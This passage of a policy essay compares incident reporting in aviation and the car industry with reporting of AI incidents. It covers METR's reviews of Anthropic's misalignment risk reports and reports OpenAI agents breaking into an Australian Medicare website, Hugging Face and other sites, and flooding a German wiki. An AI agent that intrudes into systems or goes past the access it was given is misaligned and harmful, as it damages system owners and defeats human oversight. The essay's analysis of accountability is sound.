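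The case shows that a foreign government body can get close access to a leading American model and publish unwelcome findings about it, but also that the work has become difficult even for one of the best-funded institutes in the world. A small institute could learn a lot from the British one, but it would still need skilled staff, computing power and a developer willing to cooperate. Members of the network mostly need a company's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious reason to cooperate with the British and American governments, but a smaller country may have to wait until the model is released.

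### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Foreign developers who want to copy the best existing practice would probably start with Anthropic, which leads the index. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and these reviews are a good guide to how reliable Anthropic's practice is.

In the first of these reports, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

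The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. It sets out, claim by claim, why the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would stop the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

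That is a serious weakness in a practice meant for use abroad. A framework's value lies in warning developers when a model becomes dangerous. A developer in Paris or Seoul that applied Anthropic's method to a weaker model would probably also reach the right conclusion, but for the same reason, and it might learn little about whether its safeguards work.

In November METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's previous report had listed a different threshold for automated AI research, and the company had since changed that part of its policy. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence becomes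 much more important when a company can both change the threshold and decide whether a model has crossed it.

METR's access has improved. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

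METR can get more access to a company's evidence without anyone else seeing more of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include the foreign companies that would need the evidence to learn how Anthropic judges its models.

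## How incident reporting spread in aviation and the car industry

Anthropic kept evidence from the public because it might help other AI developers. Airlines compete too, but a pilot in Nairobi can read about a mistake that an American crew made last year, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes for every airline to use. Nguyen's version of the theory that trust wins markets relies heavily on this record of sharing. Whether the record also supports the claim about market share depends on how incident reporting spread. Countries could have adopted it along with American aircraft, agreed to it in a treaty, or introduced it to keep their flights to New York.

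### Crash investigations and safety management

The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains its technical annexes. Countries must follow the standards in them or declare where they differ.

Annex 13, which dates from 1951, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate. That country must also notify the countries where the manufacturer and the airline are based, and each may send a representative. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, so investigators do not assign blame. They should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within a year if they can.

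Because Boeing is American, the US National Transportation Safety Board may take part in the investigation whenever a Boeing crashes abroad. American investigators have therefore worked with colleagues in many countries, which is one way large sales can help spread a practice. But the Chicago Convention gives French investigators the same right when an Airbus crashes, and it requires an investigation regardless of who built the aircraft.

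Annex 13 has deadlines but no penalty for missing them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that countries had completed and published only 57 percent of the investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023, according to Aviation Metric. North Asia did best, at 75 percent, ahead of North America at 70 percent.

Annex 19, which took effect in 2013, is meant to identify hazards before they cause accidents. Airlines must collect reports and data, judge which risks are serious, act on them and check whether the action worked. Each government must supervise this work and run a voluntary reporting system.

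The United States was slow to adopt safety management. ICAO's standards had called for it at airlines since 2009, but American regulators did not issue a rule requiring it until 2015. *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes how US Airways prepared for an international audit of its safety management, which the airline had based on ICAO standards "not yet required in the United States". The leading aviation country thus imported a practice that had already spread elsewhere through the treaty.

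### NASA's reports on near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines, as NASA's *ASRS* recounts.

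The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such near misses, but realised they would not trust a system run by the agency that could take away their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened and why. Before sharing the account, analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. If the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else, it normally waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported to NASA within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

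Representatives of pilots, controllers and airlines sat on an advisory committee from the start and persuaded their members to use the system. NASA also showed people that it read their reports by sending out a monthly bulletin of lessons, which had more than 80,000 readers by the early 2000s. According to NASA, the system has now collected over 1.4 million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its data cannot show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report.

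Britain started a similar programme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Australia in 1988, according to an ICAO list. Brazil, Japan and Taiwan followed between 1997 and 2000. Specialists in public bodies did the early copying. They were officials at the aviation regulator and doctors at an air force medical institute in Britain, and accident investigators in Canada and Australia.

In 1988 the people who ran these programmes formed an international group, ICASS. One of its main aims is to help other countries start and run reporting systems, according to Britain's programme, CHIRP. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ICAO encouraged its members to set up such systems, and that countries starting one could turn to the group for help. The group now has 13 members, and the list in ATSB's *The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group*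 includes China.

Market share explains little of how incident reporting spread. American companies built most of the West's jet airliners in the 1970s and 1980s, and airlines on every continent flew them, but only three countries on ICAO's list had copied the reporting system by the end of 1988. All three had close professional ties to the United States and shared its language. More countries followed from the late 1990s, as Airbus was catching up with Boeing. Flying the same aircraft did make foreign reports more useful, since the same fault may appear in different countries, but an airline could buy a Boeing even if its government did not protect pilots who admitted mistakes.

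### Access to American airports

The United States has influenced foreign governments more directly by deciding whose airlines may fly to American airports. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. In response, the FAA developed a programme to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. The programme formally began in August 1992.

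FAA inspectors judge a foreign government by ICAO's standards, not American ones. They look at its laws, inspector training and pilot licensing, among other things. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country that meets the standards is in Category 1 and one that does not is in Category 2.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. They also lose their code-sharing deals, under which an American airline sells seats on a foreign partner's flights as if they were its own. If a country that has signed an air safety agreement with the United States refuses to let inspectors visit for 60 days, the FAA puts it in Category 2.

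The early results showed how little a treaty can achieve without enforcement. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, an audit for the US Congress, reported that 16 of the first 26 countries fell short of standards they had already accepted. Some had too few inspectors to investigate violations, or no rules for punishing them. A year later, in September 1994, 17 of 30 countries met the standards, according to GAO. If both counts used the same test, at least three countries that had failed must have improved, because only ten had passed earlier and the FAA had added four.

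By 2010, the FAA had assessed 102 countries under the programme. Of these, 22 were failing, and some of the others had met the standards at their first assessment. John Barbagallo, an FAA manager, therefore overstated the programme's effect when he told a symposium that year that it had brought more than 100 countries into compliance "because the program has teeth".

Mexico is a current example of how the threat works. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021 and restored its rating about two years later, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News*. In October 2026, The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported that Mexico had until December to fix new problems, or its airlines could lose the right to add American flights. Mexico responded by giving its aviation authority more money and 100 new employees, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung*. Mexico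 remains in Category 1 for now, and the FAA should decide in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

The threat works because Mexico's airlines want to carry passengers to and from the United States, and it would work just as well if they flew only Airbuses. This is much closer to the California effect than to the influence of a dominant seller.

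There seems to be no study of whether the American assessments reduce accidents. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found that a country's fatality rate was related to its compliance with ICAO standards, as well as to its national income and population. The study supports the standards themselves, but it does not separate the effect of FAA pressure from the other reasons governments comply.

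*The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) estimates that the FAA's 2019 downgrade could cost the Malaysian economy 722.5 million ringgit, about $175 million. It also cites research on the Philippines, where an American downgrade did little economic damage but the European ban that followed did a great deal. An FAA downgrade therefore does more economic damage when other large markets act on it too.

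### Demands from partner airlines

Airlines made safety demands of their foreign partners. United Airlines, for example, required foreign and domestic partners that flew under its brand to pass IATA's safety audit, which covers about 900 standards and recommended practices. Nguyen believes that insurers pushed foreign airlines towards American safety standards, but there is little public evidence of this.

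Some of these demands were legally required. Since 2000 the US government has required American airlines to audit their foreign code-share partners, according to GAO, and the FAA accepts IATA's audit for this purpose. IATA is an international association, and its audit draws on ICAO and European rules as well as American ones.

Airlines that had passed the audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA. The audit may explain part of the difference, but careful airlines are also more likely to volunteer for it. One auditor told the 2010 symposium that some airlines asked for a preparatory visit and then never came back for the audit.

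A regulator may also not learn what an audit found, because the airline owns the report and decides who may read it. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The American airline had passed IATA's audit, but auditors had earlier found that its system for checking its own work was ineffective. The FAA's main inspector for Colgan did not have copies of the audit reports and believed that IATA's findings were minor.

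### What pilots knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the manuals. Boeing employees then hid the software's ability to also act at low speeds, such as just after take-off, from the FAA officials who set training requirements. Foreign airlines that relied on Boeing's manuals therefore knew no more than American ones. Brazil's regulator, however, did its own review and listed MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about.

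About a week after the Indonesian crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but did not name the software. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The estimate became public a year later.

Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certification of the MAX instead of fully testing the aircraft themselves. Under mutual recognition agreements, the authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the certification, and the others check selected points. The FAA, in turn, relied heavily on Boeing. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains that the company engineers who checked aircraft for the FAA had once reported directly to the agency, but that Boeing chose and managed them under a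 later system. In internal surveys cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), 39 percent of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

By March 2019 more than 50 airlines were flying nearly 400 of these aircraft. Boeing's large market share had spread the flaw, and the gap in the manuals, around the world within two years. Because countries recognized each other's safety approvals, one authority's mistake affected the others too. Mutual recognition carries the same risk for cars.

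After the second crash, other countries stopped waiting for the FAA to act. China grounded the MAX first, on March 11, and Indonesia followed later that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. Canada followed on March 13, and the United States a few hours later. Ethiopia sent the crashed plane's flight recorders to France rather than the United States for analysis.

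The mutual recognition agreements survived, but foreign regulators began to do more of their own checks. The European regulator insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and carried out its own test flights. It let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and set some different conditions. China approved the changes in December 2021. The US Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and allows fines if they do not.

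ICAO evaluated U.S. aviation oversight in 2007 and not again until July 2024, when it gave the country a score of 89.08 percent, according to the FAA. The FAA approved the MAX in 2017, about ten years after the last outside assessment of its own supervision, while it was sending inspectors to judge other countries.

### Ford's tyre replacements abroad

Rules for how a car must be built do not help a regulator if the company does not report problems it discovers later. In the 1990s, Ford fitted many Explorer sport utility vehicles with Firestone tyres whose tread could peel off at speed, sometimes causing the car to roll over. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2001) describes what Ford did about the problem abroad.

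In August 1999 Ford began offering free replacement tyres to Explorer owners in the Persian Gulf region, including Saudi Arabia. It warned them by letter that the tread might separate and that they could lose control. Ford made a similar offer in Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000, and in Venezuela that May. Each time it blamed unusual local driving habits and conditions, though Americans also drove Explorers fast in hot places such as Texas and Arizona.

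Ford did not tell NHTSA about the first of these campaigns when it began, and later said that no regulation required it to. American law required carmakers to send NHTSA copies of what they told owners and dealers about defects, but the regulation did not specifically mention cars used outside the United States. In a March 1999 memo that came out during the congressional investigation, a Ford manager noted that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about the Gulf plan because they thought the American authorities would have to be told.

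NHTSA learned of the foreign campaigns only after opening its own investigation on May 2, 2000. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres in the United States in August 2000, a year after Ford had acted in the Gulf. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 US deaths, some of which an earlier warning might have prevented.

Ford was one of the world's largest carmakers and sold the Explorer in all of these countries. Yet it stayed silent in one country about a danger it knew of in another, because reporting it would have been expensive and the law did not clearly require it.

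### The TREAD Act

Congress responded within months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on November 1, 2000. Under the act, if a manufacturer decides to conduct a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, provided the same or a substantially similar product is on sale in the United States. The same deadline applies when a foreign government tells the manufacturer that it must conduct one.

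That September the carmakers' association, whose members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, tried to show that no law was necessary by telling NHTSA that its members would report foreign campaigns voluntarily. Congress made reporting compulsory anyway. Its committee had concluded that NHTSA lacked the data to spot the tyre problem, partly because the agency had not received information about Ford's foreign campaigns.

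The duty extends well beyond American territory. NHTSA explained that a Japanese carmaker could let its American importer file the reports, but would break the law if it failed to keep the importer informed. Manufacturers therefore had to set up ways to report recalls from every country where they sold similar cars. The American law thus changed what foreign companies do abroad, but as a condition of selling to Americans.

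The first reports under the new law varied in quality. Ford told NHTSA that it was replacing faulty brake parts on certain vehicles in Thailand, Malaysia and Fiji, and that it did not sell the model in the United States. But it did not say whether similar vehicles sold in the United States used the same brake parts. NHTSA proposed to standardise the required contents of the reports. NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns* shows that the duty to report still applies, including to small manufacturers and makers of child seats.

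The TREAD Act requires manufacturers to tell the American regulator, NHTSA, about a recall in Saudi Arabia, but it does not require them to tell the Saudi regulator about a recall in the United States. Saudi officials can read NHTSA's public notices, but Saudi Arabia needs its own law to make manufacturers notify them directly.

### Features that made people report

The reporting systems in aviation and the car industry rely on different mixtures of protection and pressure:

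| System | Who receives the report | Protection for the reporter | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash investigation under Annex 13 | ICAO and the other countries involved | Investigators do not assign blame | 30 days for the preliminary report | None in the treaty |
| NASA's near-miss reports | NASA | Anonymity and limited immunity | 10 days to qualify for immunity | None |
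| Foreign car recalls under the TREAD Act | NHTSA | Very little | 5 working days | Fines |

Protection matters most when people could lose a job or licence by admitting a problem. Pilots who report to NASA gain some protection, so the system does not need to penalise pilots who stay silent, and other countries could copy it without pressure from Washington. Those countries also had to choose a recipient that pilots would trust. Canada and Australia used accident investigators, who could not suspend a licence, and Britain's programme is now an independent charity.

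A company that has found an expensive defect knows that reporting it may lead to a recall and lawsuits, and anonymity offers little protection when everyone knows who made the product. It needs a deadline, because otherwise it can go on investigating for months, and a penalty large enough to affect its decision. The TREAD Act raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from less than $1 million to $15 million. It also introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for people who deliberately mislead NHTSA about defects that cause death or serious injury.

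The law also has to specify which events a company must report. NHTSA proposed to count an extended warranty, or even a warning to dealers, as a safety campaign if it concerned safety, whether or not the manufacturer admitted a problem. Ford had called its offer in the Gulf an "Owner Notification Program", so a law that covered only recalls might have let it stay silent again.

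## Reporting AI incidents to other countries

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia what its agent had done, although the United States had made carmakers report foreign recalls to its own regulator. In November Australia's minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which give an unusually detailed record of how news of an AI incident gets from one country to another.

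### The Medicare intrusion

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a Medicare website where anyone could download totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent hacked into the Medicare site.

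OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Canberra time, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity team found the message about 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday.

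The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, 29 more before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A legal reporting deadline usually runs from when a company discovers an incident, so it would have shortened only the 29 days. OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely to record the intrusion sooner.

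### What each side said

OpenAI explained in its email that the agent had found a way to give the server instructions through the public website without a password. It had read parts of the site's internal code and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept its access.

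The government agreed that the agent had reached no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). But he was worried that the agent had got past a barrier without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI at first told the public less than it had told Services Australia. Its email to the agency mentioned the test file two weeks before Albanese said, in September, that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm his statement. The two sides therefore seemed to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything.

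By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, not just the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that staff had seen the intrusion as a technical problem, so they wrote to technical contacts.

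A company can reasonably wait a day or two for the facts to rule out a false alarm, but that is a poor excuse for waiting 29 days, particularly since the email still left the government unsure of what had happened. Gallagher said officials became confident only after OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its method of notifying the government unacceptable. But his government had failed to notice the intrusion for almost three months, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

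### Harm without a sale

No Australian had bought or used the agent that entered the Medicare site. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, but the agent could have done the same thing if the company had no customers there. The safeguards in OpenAI's products did not protect Australians, because this agent ran without them. Even a country that buys all its AI from careful companies, or buys none, can be harmed by a developer's experiments in another country.

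OpenAI's sales in Australia may have helped the country afterwards, because a company with many Australian customers has good reason to take the prime minister's call and send an executive to Sydney. A small country with few ChatGPT subscribers might have received the same email but much less attention. As in the California effect, this influence comes from the value of a country's market, so a country can have it even if the seller brings no reporting practice with its products.

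The other problem was that Australia had no office responsible for receiving such a report, though it had plenty of people who would have understood one. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency did not know that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

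An inbox for tips from the public is a sensible place to report an ordinary software flaw. The people who read it are probably looking for flaws to repair, and they did repair the vulnerability OpenAI reported. But when an AI company admits that its own agent has broken into a government system, the report should also reach people who can ask what else the agent did and whether it entered other systems.

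### Australia's planned law

On November 10 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but it did not publish the review. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027. A new AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not quickly tell the government about cybersecurity incidents or do not allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

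The government has not yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The recommendations call for time limits on reporting, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants companies to report immediately when AI goes rogue, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes another recommendation, to protect developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. This would resemble the protection that American pilots get when they report to NASA. Australia already limits how agencies can use some of the information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks.

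The review also suggested making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. This could undermine the protection for people who report incidents. An engineer who finds a worrying log may ask a lawyer before telling the government, and the lawyer may advise saying as little as possible. Aviation dealt with this problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not crimes, and Australia will have to decide where to draw a similar line.

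The law's reach is also uncertain. Albanese said the safeguards would apply to companies "when operating in Australia", in the words of The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). If that means selling a product there, the law would cover OpenAI but not a foreign laboratory that has no Australian customers and loses control of an agent. The bill could instead apply whenever a developer's system enters an Australian computer, but Australia would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in the country.

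### Who must report under current law

Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that someone broke into. That does not help if the victim has not noticed. The newer AI laws put duties on developers, but nearly all of them send the report to the lawmaker's own officials:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does harm abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the EU country where it happened | No |
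| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most advanced models | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not clearly stated |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, if it meets the definition |
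| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, if it meets the definition |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Incidents that officials would grade as "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Not by itself |
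| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No trigger for single incidents | None | Science ministry, which receives reports on risk management | Only effects on South Korea's market or users |

In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027. The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models were already in force, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

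The AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for this. Signatories, including OpenAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A break-in at a government website might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but an internal agent that a company never sells in the EU may fall outside the law. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have to tell the AI Office in Brussels, not the Australian government.

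California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with the model's parameters. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Medicare intrusion met any of these conditions.

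SB 53 lets California pass reports on to its governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. If a model OpenAI built in San Francisco injured people in Sydney, the company would have to tell California, but Australia would have to rely on OpenAI or California choosing to tell it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. If deadlines like these had applied to the Medicare case and started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15 under New York's rule and by August 27 under California's. OpenAI's email would have been late under either rule.

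China's rules require the fastest reporting, but they cover cybersecurity incidents in general, not AI specifically. They took effect in November 2025 and apply to companies that run networks or online services in China. A leak of more than a million people's personal data, for example, counts as a "relatively major" incident. Amendments to China's cybersecurity law raised penalties from January 2026. Because the rules concern harm to China, they would not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had entered an Australian website.

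South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting individual ones. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, has warned that AI companies may not know how far existing law covers them, White reports. Her warning is fair for privacy and cybersecurity law, and Australian officials considered whether the intrusion itself was a crime. But even if an intrusion is a crime, failing to report it is usually not an offence unless a law requires reporting.

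### OpenAI's disclosures at home and abroad

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It has also told more than 100 organisations around the world about cybersecurity incidents, Kwon said. The company was using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending over $500,000 a day to review old records for more cases. Few of the published cases would have met California's definition of a reportable incident, so the public knows much more than it would if OpenAI had disclosed only what the law required.

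This openness came after an embarrassing start. On September 4, outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The agents had left about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

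OpenAI responded that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company also promised to publish a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Five days later, it sent the email to Services Australia. The bad publicity may have hastened that email, but nothing in the public record proves that it did.

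OpenAI had been silent about American sites too, so the German and Australian cases don't show that it was more open with Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had linked some of the agents' activity to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where the agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log. Ford warned customers abroad before it told its regulator at home, whereas OpenAI was slow in both places and had no clear duty to report in either.

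Americans had better ways to press for answers about the incidents they knew of. On August 10, twenty-nine members of Congress demanded OpenAI's logs from the Hugging Face break-in, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. OpenAI replied on August 31, pointing to its own accounts and to studies by outside researchers such as METR. Greg Casar, who co-led the effort, called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs. By then OpenAI had had a record of the Medicare intrusion for at least 19 days, and Australia still did not know about it.

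A proper test of whether companies treat foreigners worse would compare, by country, how long each of the 100 or more organisations waited for a warning. OpenAI has not published those dates. If it did, researchers could also check whether governments in its larger markets received warnings sooner than those in smaller ones.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company may also learn that a foreign user seems dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia, Canada, who had described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided not to because it did not see a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its threshold for doing so. On February 10, 2026, the same person killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

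The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal discussion later that month, and OpenAI confirmed it. The company had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. Under pressure from Canadian ministers, it lowered its threshold for reporting accounts and promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

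An earlier report might not have prevented the killings. Many people write violent fiction or say things in anger, and a company that reported them all would expose private conversations and overwhelm the police with false alarms. The right threshold for reporting is therefore much harder to choose than in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew that its own agent had done something wrong and no customer's privacy was at stake. A law on AI incidents that covers only malfunctions would also miss the Canadian case, since the model may not have malfunctioned.

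Reporting across borders works better for child sexual abuse material. American law requires online companies to report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police in other countries. Most of its reports concern users outside the United States. American companies' large foreign user base helps to protect children abroad because the law requires the companies to report and the centre knows which foreign police force to send each report to. By contrast, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report threats of violence.

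### The case for voluntary disclosure

Australia's bill will not reach parliament until 2027, but voluntary disclosure can start immediately. It can also cover events that lawmakers did not anticipate. When New York and California drafted their definitions, few people would have thought to include a swarm of agents filling up an abandoned German wiki. Such cases may still be useful warnings, because an agent that gets around a small obstacle may later get around a more important one.

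Companies may also write more frankly when they are not answering a regulator that can fine them. NASA's experience with pilots supports this, but its system protects the people who report, and an AI company that publishes an incident gets no such protection. After Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations' systems, 22 members of Congress wrote to its chief executive about the breaches. A competitor that had looked less carefully, or had kept quiet, would have avoided that scrutiny.

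The main weakness of relying on goodwill is that the company that discloses the most incidents looks the most dangerous, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. This probably helps explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A duty that covers all developers does less damage to an open company's reputation than disclosing alone.

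OpenAI also chooses which incidents to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the nineteen cases are nearly all of its serious incidents or a small fraction of them. They also can't work out how often its agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. In the German case, the outside researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which they could do because it was public. A break-in at a private company's database may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

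### Sharing reports between governments

Governments could share reports more easily if they all asked for the same information. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 items, such as what happened, who suffered harm, how severe it was and what kind of AI system was involved. Those who use the framework must fill in only seven, so a country with few specialists can still complete a report.

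Like other shared formats, the framework becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, but it does not require companies to file reports or governments to forward them. Australia could have adopted the framework in full and still have waited until September for a completed report.

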